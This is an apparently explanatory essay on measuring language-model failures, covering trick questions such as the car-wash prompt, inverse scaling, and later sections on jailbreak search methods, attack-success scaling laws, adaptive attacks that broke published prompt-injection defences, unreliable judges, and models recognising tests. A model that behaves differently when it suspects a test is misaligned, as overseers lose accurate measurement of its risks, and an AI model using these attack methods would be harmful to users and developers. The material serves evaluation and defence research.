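A model that advises walking to a car wash may not know that the car has to be there, or it may know and not apply the knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) investigated this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for help with tasks that cannot work. In one, somebody wants to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper wants to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain six numbers on average,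 which encourage the model to start calculating. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not then give a plan or a price.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. Eight models avoided it in less than 30% of requests, and MiniMax-M2.7 avoided it in 8.8%.

Wu and colleagues selected the requests for causing failures, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. An AI model wrote each request, and a group of four strong models tried to answer it. If the answering model spotted the trap too easily, the first model rewrote the request to disguise it better. Requests that produced failures and sounded natural could enter the final set. The four answering models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) were also among the 12 in the final test. The selection put them at a particular disadvantage, so even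 the ranking of the models is uncertain.

The definition of failure is also strict. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of requests and never mentioned the problem in 28.6%. In another 44.0%, it mentioned the problem but still did what the user had asked. If a warning counted as a success, its success rate would be about 71%.

Wu and colleagues questioned four of the models again about these answers, in which the model had noticed the problem but complied. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the impossible step was feasible. The models clearly rejected it in 90 to 97% of cases. Keeping the original request and adding a gentle hint that the task might be impossible worked about as well for three of the models, but worked in only 60% of cases for Claude 4.6.

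The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. Their evidence supports this for the cases they tested, where the model's first answer had already shown some awareness of the problem. They did not repeat the questions for requests where the model had never mentioned the problem, and in those cases the model may lack the knowledge.

Telling models to check the physical requirements first also helped, raising GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. To find out how much of the gain comes from better judgement, testers would need a matching set of tasks that look suspicious but are possible, as in CORE-100.

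### How far the measured boundary reaches

The text around a question can change the answer as much as the distance does. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a structured reasoning instruction called STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the car wash 100 m away. With STAR as the only instruction, the model answered "drive" 100 times out of 100. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the same instruction produced 0 and 6 right answers out of 20. Four of those six never mentioned that the car had to be there, while five other answers in the same set mentioned it but did not recommend driving.

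Written reasoning probably matters too. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a personal newsletter, chorrocks reports that all the GPT models they tried in ChatGPT failed with the "thinking" setting off, and that all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. This is one user's experience, but Li and colleagues' sweep read the score before the model had written any reasoning, so the boundary they measured may shift or disappear when a model reasons first.

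Newer models still give mixed answers. Opper runs a public service that puts a question to several models at once, and its undated polls include some models from mid-2026. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all answered "drive". In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which used the original wording, Claude Fable 5 answered "walk" and suggested that the owner could drop off the keys on foot. In a larger poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive", though many of the models were older.

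The same model often changes its answer between polls. Across those last two polls and two more by Opper with the car wash 50 m away, GPT-5.5 answered "drive" three times out of four and Grok 4.3 twice out of four. When Opper moved the car wash to two feet away, five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, first chose walking. All five switched to driving after Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the car would stay behind. Each poll took only one answer per model, and none included the leading models of late 2026, so the polls cannot settle whether such errors vanish in the next model.

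One can therefore measure the point at which a model starts to go wrong, but so far only in a narrow sense. Li and colleagues located a boundary along one dimension, distance, for one family of questions, about errands that require bringing the car. It holds for particular open-weight models answering in a fixed format. To get the same curve for a closed chatbot that does not reveal its token probabilities, a tester would have to sample answers instead. With 100 samples at each of the 14 distances, one wording of one question would require 1,400 answers.

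## Do newer and larger models stop making the mistakes that odd prompts exposed?

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2, then OpenAI's latest language model, got wrong. One described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later that year, after OpenAI introduced the much larger GPT-3, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new set. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

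People have since tried these prompts on several later models. The mistakes can seem to disappear or persist, depending on whether a tester repeats the old prompts or looks for new ones.

### Old prompts and new ones

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried 15 of the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly one marks. It scored 4.5 on the six that the original GPT-3 had failed, including half a mark for a story about a lawyer who wears a swimsuit to court. Alexander concluded that such failures last only a year or two, until the next model gets the prompts right.

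Some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. The newer model finished "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", although most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English, so another language is a reasonable way to continue the sentence. When he asked about a Trenton native's first language instead, the model answered "English".

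The next day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he argued that anyone who tried could still break them, because they lacked a world model, an internal picture of how objects, people and causes behave. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined the bet in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to succeed.

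Davis had meanwhile rerun the full set of GPT-3 questions and found a much smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse. He noticed a bias in Alexander's method, which retested only the prompts that the old model had failed. Suppose two equally good versions of a model each have a 50% chance of failing on any of 100 prompts. The first version fails on about 50. If a tester gives only those 50 to the second version, it gets about 25 right, which looks like progress. The tester never sees that the second version would fail on about 25 of the prompts that the first got right.

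This bias cannot explain GPT-4's results on the prompts from Alexander's post. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a user gave it all 15 prompts, and it answered every one correctly. A model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Marcus's prediction is compatible with this result, because a perfect score on old prompts does not mean that new failures are hard to find. Suppose an old model fails on one everyday question in five and its successor on one in fifty. If their failures are unrelated, the successor has about a 74% chance of correctly answering 15 out of 15 questions that the old model failed. A critic trying new questions at random would still need only about 50, on average, to find a failure, and fewer if they knew where models are weak. Marcus predicted that failures would persist but become rarer and harder to find. He expected that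 GPT-4 might make fewer glaring mistakes per attempt and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one.

The same thing happened with pictures. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. Early models tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) traces the scores:

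| Date | Model | Scenes correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (Alexander's own marking) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

The bet required only one correct image out of ten for each scene, so a model that drew a scene wrongly 80% of the time would still have had an 89% chance of passing it. GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. But when Alexander asked for a harder scene, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key, it made mistakes. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus reported finding half a dozen other failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

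A public forecasting question on whether Marcus will still be able to get chatbots to make glaring mistakes in 2028 has more exact terms. The answer is yes if he, or someone in his role, finds three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could answer and a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Glitch tokens and similar tricks don't count. Three such prompts in the failure region for t = 0.5 would therefore be enough, even if they are rare in ordinary use. The car wash question is a candidate, though more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey also got it wrong. Forecasters betting play money put the chance of yes at 43%, apparently in 2025, before the current models.

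### Do developers fix famous prompts one by one?

Marcus also objected that success on a published prompt proves little. The prompt may have entered the training data, and a developer can pay people to write more examples like it. The model would then answer the published prompt correctly and still fail on similar ones.

Alexander had anticipated this in 2022. He also tried a conceptually similar prompt for each of Marcus's, and he reported that OpenAI had not simply added the originals by hand. He gave no scores for these checks, and they could not rule out that OpenAI had trained the model on many questions of the same type.

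The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. The test is so well known that people suspect AI companies of training their models for it. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran a more systematic test, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including Willison's. He gave each prompt three times to seven models from different companies and had another model score the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5.

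If companies had trained their models for the famous prompt, the pictures for it should have been unusually good. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. A bicycle may be harder to draw than a skateboard, so Castillo also estimated how much better each company did on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together than the difficulty of the drawing would predict. Only one of the 21 estimates, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The largest boost for the exact combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, which was also within the range of chance.

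The study makes it unlikely that one company trained heavily on pelicans in particular. It could easily have missed a smaller effort, because the estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. The estimates also compare each company with the average of all seven, so if every company had trained equally hard on pelicans, the higher scores would look as if pelicans were just easy to draw. The only evidence against this shared training is that the pelican pictures ranked low.

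Castillo also could not detect training on SVG pictures in general, which he notes Google does openly. But such training would improve drawings of an otter on a scooter as well as the pelican, so it would reduce the weakness itself rather than just hide its best-known example. Willison (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, praised the study and said he had occasionally run his own checks with other animals and vehicles.

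### Errors that grew with scale

Some mistakes became more common as models grew, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to collect examples and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. They measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which varied by a factor of about 100,000 across their models. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

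In one task, models had to end a quotation with the word "heavy" after being given its opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", because they had learned the proverb more thoroughly. In another, models had to choose which a beagle is *not*: a type of dog or a type of pigeon. Small models guessed and got about half of such questions right. Many larger ones did worse than guessing, because they identified a beagle as a dog but missed the "not".

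The trend could also reverse. On the beagle question, a still larger model might account for the "not" and answer correctly, so that accuracy would fall at first and then rise with model size. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance followed this U-shaped curve on six tasks, improved steadily on one, and kept getting worse on four. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four. The tasks were still far from solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

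GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on a logic task that earlier large models had failed, but on the altered proverbs it did worse than chance and every GPT-3 model. By 2025 most of the old tasks had become easy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. All three models scored above 98% on the logic task, and on two tasks with misleading examples most answers were nearly perfect.

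The logic result is weaker than it looks because the correct answer to every question in that task is "Yes". A model that always says yes scores 100%, and one that always says no scores zero. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is why most models scored near 0% or 100%. Matched pairs of questions with opposite answers, like those in CORE-100, would show whether newer models apply the rule.

Larger models eventually did worse on one task, which was to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them. The smallest models could not do it and somewhat larger ones did it well, but the largest models' greater capability made them more inclined to follow the commands. This error can be a security problem because many companies now connect chatbots to email and web pages that strangers can write to.

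Newer work still finds questions on which small models beat large ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 such problems out of 1,485. On these, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1% and models with at least 70 billion averaged 41.5%. The study picked these problems because the small models had done better on them, so some of that gap is luck that would disappear on a rerun. According to the title, limiting answer length can also reverse the ranking, which suggests that large models sometimes fail by writing too much.

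### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A larger model can also give both more right answers and more wrong ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text-editing tasks. They asked each question in 15 natural phrasings and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

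Suppose an early model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong. A later one answers 65 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The later model is more accurate, but a user who asks it a question is also more likely to receive a false answer. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of failures that are wrong answers,

i / (a + i),

where i is the number of incorrect answers and a the number of avoidant ones. In this invented example it rises from 20/60, or 33%, to 30/35, or 86%. In the real data it rose with training compute, and it was also higher in models that had received further training to follow instructions and please human raters. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

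Much of what Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance in the early models was text that made no sense as an answer, so it is not good evidence that those models were cautious. A user could at least see that such text was useless, whereas a plausible wrong answer gives no such warning.

They also looked for a range of questions so easy that the models never failed, but hardly found one, because the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came mostly on medium and hard questions. A model might add enormous numbers correctly but fail on "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". The later models gave more consistent answers across different phrasings, though some inconsistency remained.

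The newest models in the study date from 2023, and none used the long written reasoning or external tools that are now common. Newer models make fewer errors, at least in some subjects. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), five models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly, including new ones experts wrote for the test. They made mistakes mainly on questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer, so asking a second chatbot to check the first helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

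### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them write out more reasoning before they answer, which uses more computing power for each question rather than for training. In 2025, Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models' answers worse.

In one test, models read that someone has two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and had to say how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% when it reasoned at length about the irrelevant probabilities. In one example, it had to count a board game and a video game. With reasoning off, it answered "2". With a long reasoning budget, it took a 13% probability from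 the text, multiplied 13 by two, reasoning that the total was probably even, and answered "26".

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell more steeply. When the question contained five distractions, its accuracy was 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. But the model chose how long to reason in this experiment, and a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, R1 did not show this drop, but Claude Opus 4 still did. Extra reasoning can therefore cause errors in some models, but R1's figures alone do not prove it.

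The problem also appeared only on certain tasks and in certain models. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distraction was computer code, and more reasoning did little harm on standard arithmetic tests. The models tested are now more than a year old. What models have since achieved in mathematics shows that long reasoning does not have to go wrong, because proving a difficult theorem takes a long chain of correct steps.

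### What an isolated error still shows

Six years after GPT-2 gave five as the answer to two plus one, AI systems were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, ranks this problem among the most important open questions in group theory. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that criticised how AI companies were approaching mathematics. Even so, they wrote that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. In October, OpenAI released more results, which fill 372 papers according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*.

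An error by one model is therefore poor evidence of what its successors will be able to do. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus described the failures as evidence that researchers should consider other approaches, and put the chance that AI would need a fundamental change of method at 90%. He had never called the failures proof of a limit. The mathematical results don't settle whether AI needed such a change, because today's systems are more than enlarged copies of GPT-3. Many reason in writing before they answer, and some use other programs. Whether Marcus or Alexander can claim to have been right depends on whether these additions count as a change of method.

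An odd error can still help show how a model works. The psychologist Pinker saw Marcus and Davis's prompts as tests of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, which is a separate question from whether larger models will be useful. Such tests also require knowing how people do on the same questions. Alexander gave his questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, against 63% for the newer GPT-3. On 15 questions, that is a difference of one and a half answers. One child proves little, but the example shows that a silly mistake does not by itself mean a model lacks a world model, since the child presumably has one and made mistakes too.

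One reason a system can prove a famous theorem and still miscount two games may be that mathematicians can check a proof. A system that rarely finds a valid proof can try hundreds of times, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can discard the failures. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or how often it failed. The theorems are proved either way, but the failure rate would help readers judge how the same system would do on questions without a checker.

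Someone who asks a chatbot an everyday question usually gets one answer and has no program to test it, so how often the model fails matters more to them than the hardest problem it has solved. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed to complete it in at least one run.

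## What does it prove when a search for jailbreaks succeeds or fails?

People often come across odd prompts by accident, but testers usually have to search for jailbreaks. They take a list of harmful requests, try many prompts for each one, and count the requests for which the model gives the forbidden help. There are five common ways to search:

- People write prompts by hand and revise them after each refusal.
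- Template attacks put the request into wording that has worked before.
- Repeated sampling sends many random variations of the request until one succeeds.
- Rewriting attacks use a second language model to revise the prompt after each answer.
- Optimisation attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the prompt make a harmful answer more likely.

A verified success proves that a failing prompt exists, but not that the model fails on it often. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used repeated sampling to jailbreak the leading models of the time. When they resent successful prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A prompt with a 20% elicitation probability is inside the failure region for t = 0.1 but outside it for t = 0.5.

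A failed search proves less than a successful one, because a different method might have found a prompt that works. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran several searches on the same open models, with at most ten queries per request. On Qwen3-4B, an optimisation attack succeeded for 36% of the requests and a rewriting attack for 98%. The choice of search can also change which model looks safer. On a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the optimisation attack succeeded more often than on the original (67%), but the rewriting attack succeeded less often (75%).

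Giving every search the same number of queries does not make the comparison fair either. The optimisation attack needed about 18 times as much computation as the template attack to succeed on half of the requests on another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Even for a single request and a single method, a run of failures doesn't prove that the method can't succeed. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. But it could easily be 0.1%, since 1,000 attempts would then all fail about 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

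This calculation assumes that the attempts differ. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 mostly produces the same answer, so it counts as little more than one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that testers count the distinct answers and divide by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means nearly every attempt produced a new answer.

A search can also find nothing even when failing inputs exist. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models for which they knew the true probability of certain rare outputs, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that produced the rarest outputs, so they estimated the probability of those outputs as zero. The outputs were single tokens, not harmful answers, but a search for rare jailbreaks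 could fail in the same way.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose a tester has a long list of harmful requests, and every attempt has the same chance p of success. The share of requests still unbroken after k attempts each is

(1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, only 0.004% of the requests are left after 1,000 attempts.

In practice, some requests are much harder to break than others. Let p vary across requests according to a Beta(1,99) distribution, whose density is 99(1 − p)^98. The average is still 1%, but about 63% of the requests are below it, some of them far below. To find the share still unbroken, average (1 − p)^k over all the requests:

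∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99/(99 + k).

| Attempts per request | Unbroken if every request has a 1% chance | Unbroken if chances vary around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

After ten attempts, a tester can hardly tell the two cases apart, but after 1,000 the results are very different. When the chance of success varies between requests, jailbreaks succeed early on the easy ones and the hard ones remain. For requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts, the next attempt has, on average, only a 1 in 1,100 chance of success.

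Hughes and colleagues saw success keep rising over a similar range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help for 0.6% of requests when they asked once in plain words, for 41% within 100 random variations, and for 78% within 10,000. Across many models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have fallen, the left side is nearly equal to the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about 10^b. In the Beta(1,99) example, the unbroken share is close to 99/k for large k, so b is 1.

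Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the power law comes from. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all requests shrinks more slowly because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Success rose faster than a power law because the attack broke every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

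Testers can use the results of a small attack to forecast how often a larger one will succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a Beta distribution to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at first but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

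Whether success keeps following a power law depends on the hardest requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, distinguish two cases. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, the unbroken share falls polynomially, as a power of k. If every request has at least some minimum chance m, the share also shrinks by a factor of (1 − m)^k, which is exponential. Adding a minimum of 0.5% to the Beta(1,99) example leaves

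0.995^k · 99/(99 + k),

or 0.06% of requests after 1,000 attempts instead of 9%. Halder and colleagues observed the exponential pattern when they used strong attacks on weak models. A stronger GPT model kept to the polynomial one under attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of this picture. In up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests to small open models, the exponent b kept rising instead of staying constant. Biroli attributes the exponential pattern to the limited number of requests in a test. In the Beta(1,99) example, about nine of 100 requests would not yet be jailbroken after 1,000 attempts, and about one after 10,000. From then on the curve describes a single request, for which the decline is always exponential. Biroli's own formula, fitted to 100 variations of each request, predicted the results at 10,000 attempts more accurately than Feng and colleagues'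 formula did. But nobody has shown that any of these formulas holds far beyond its tested range.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

All these forecasts assume that the attacker keeps using the same method, but a real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email so that a chatbot reading it will act against its user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%.

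| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text stresses the user's task | above 95% |
| RPO | A protective instruction accompanies the request | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against known attacks | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training against known attacks | 96% |
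| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test task reveals tampering | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | A second run with a different task reveals tampering | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The original results were so much better partly because many of them came from fixed test sets of published attack prompts that had worked on earlier models. Developers often use similar prompts to build the defence. A filter that had only memorised 1,000 published jailbreaks would reduce their success rate to 0% but stop no other attacks. An attacker can keep changing a prompt until it gets through, and so can reach parts of the failure region that the test set never covered.

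Some developers had also run automated attacks, but with small budgets or without adjusting them to the defence. Adapting the attack made a large difference against Circuit Breakers. Hughes and colleagues' random variations, which took no account of the defence, succeeded for 52% of requests after 10,000 attempts, while Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded for all of them.

People did even better than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. We can't infer much about what a single person could do, because the comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, but it does show that the program missed failures that people could find.

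Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and in attacks on filters they gave the attack program the filter's confidence. They tested each defence separately, on different tasks, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. A broken defence can still be useful against attackers with less skill or patience, as Nasr and colleagues say of the filters.

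Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues write in the current version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". In their own tests of the 70-billion-parameter version, simple prompt injections succeeded 0.5% of the time and an optimisation attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the same optimisation attack on the model without the defensive training. The training therefore roughly halved the optimisation attack's success rate, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 0.5% result alone.

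A separate study, *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, used AI coding assistants as attackers. The assistants read the code of the defences, worked out the defences' hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50 to 60% against three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON. Attackers may therefore no longer need expertise to adapt an attack to a particular defence.

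### When the judge is wrong

Testers usually let another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues' results depended heavily on the kind of judge, but even judges of the same kind can disagree widely. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave three judge models the same instructions and answers. The reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on the judge. All three were small models, and stronger ones might agree more.

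Some of the mistakes judge models make are obvious to a person. In one case, a judge model recorded a success for an answer that used the right vocabulary but was about a different, harmless subject.

Repeated sampling makes even rare mistakes important. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is

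1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

The tester would report an attack success rate of 63% for a model that never failed. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by checking every flagged answer themselves.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. Judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers, because this collection left out the clear refusals that the first judge had recognised. Biroli's results also varied with the judge. In a human check, 14% of the answers flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another.

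An answer labelled harmful may also be useless to an attacker. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. That makes sense for measuring whether safety training held, but it overstates how much help an attacker would get.

Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 answers. The evaluator missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and 33% of those in biology, but rarely raised false alarms. A low success rate can therefore come from a judge that misses jailbreaks as well as from a safe model.

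Davis and colleagues propose a method that reduces false alarms. A language model reads only the answer and writes the request that the answer would satisfy. A judge then compares this reconstruction, along with decoys that ask for something slightly different, with the original request. The answer counts as a success only if the reconstruction matches the original better than most of the decoys do. For the attack on which the three judges disagreed most, the method reduced the gap between them from 82 percentage points to 12. It missed some real jailbreaks, because an answer can be harmful without containing enough detail to reconstruct the request.

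### When the model recognises the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model might recognise a test from a well-known question, an invented company or a scenario too tidy to be real. If it then behaves more cautiously, the test underestimates how often it would fail in real use.

Suppose a prompt elicits a failure 0.1% of the time when the conversation looks like a test and 2% of the time when it looks real. In 100 attempts, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a real user has about an 87% chance. More attempts in the same test would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. To detect the difference, the tester has to make the conversation more realistic and see whether the answers change.

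The bias could also go the other way, if a model helps with a dangerous request because it thinks the situation is fictional. But that would still be a real jailbreak, since an attacker could send the same text. So if a model can tell it is being tested, that is more reason to doubt a failed search than a successful one.

### How reliable is the search?

Searching has been a very reliable way to find at least some failures. Hughes and colleagues jailbroke all eight text models they tested on at least half of the requests, and Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and many leading models now resist the older methods, so an equally large search may find less today. But a search that starts with a fixed list of old prompts is a poor test of any model.

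Searching is much less reliable for finding the worst failure. Most searches stop at the first success, which may be a prompt that rarely works. A successful search can also miss much more efficient attacks. With random variations alone, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to break 74% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined the variations with another known attack, they needed 274, and even that attack may not be the best one. "Worst" could also mean the most dangerous answer, which a success rate does not measure.

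No search comes close to mapping the whole failure region, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. Researchers can sort prompts by topic or style and sample from each group, but the maps Munshi and colleagues made this way still had large gaps. An empty area may contain no failures, or only failures that the search did not find.

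## How often do failures occur when nobody is trying to cause them?

A search for jailbreaks shows where a model fails but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because the searcher picks prompts that are likely to cause failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set consists of real users' messages that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports results on this set alongside the rates at which GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT. The model gave harassing answers to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but only 0.06% of its answers to ChatGPT users were harassing.

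No fixed factor converts failure rates on challenging prompts into rates in real use. Harassment was about 330 times as common on the challenging prompts as in real use, and sexual content about 60 times. Extremist content appeared in none of the answers to the challenging prompts, but in about 5 in 100,000 answers in real use.

### What a clean test shows

The simplest way to measure frequency is to draw prompts at random from a stated source and count the failures. Often there are none. If each prompt has an independent chance p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

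(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if n random prompts produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nobody in a small group of patients has come to harm. It credits the statistician Hanley, who published the rule in 1983.

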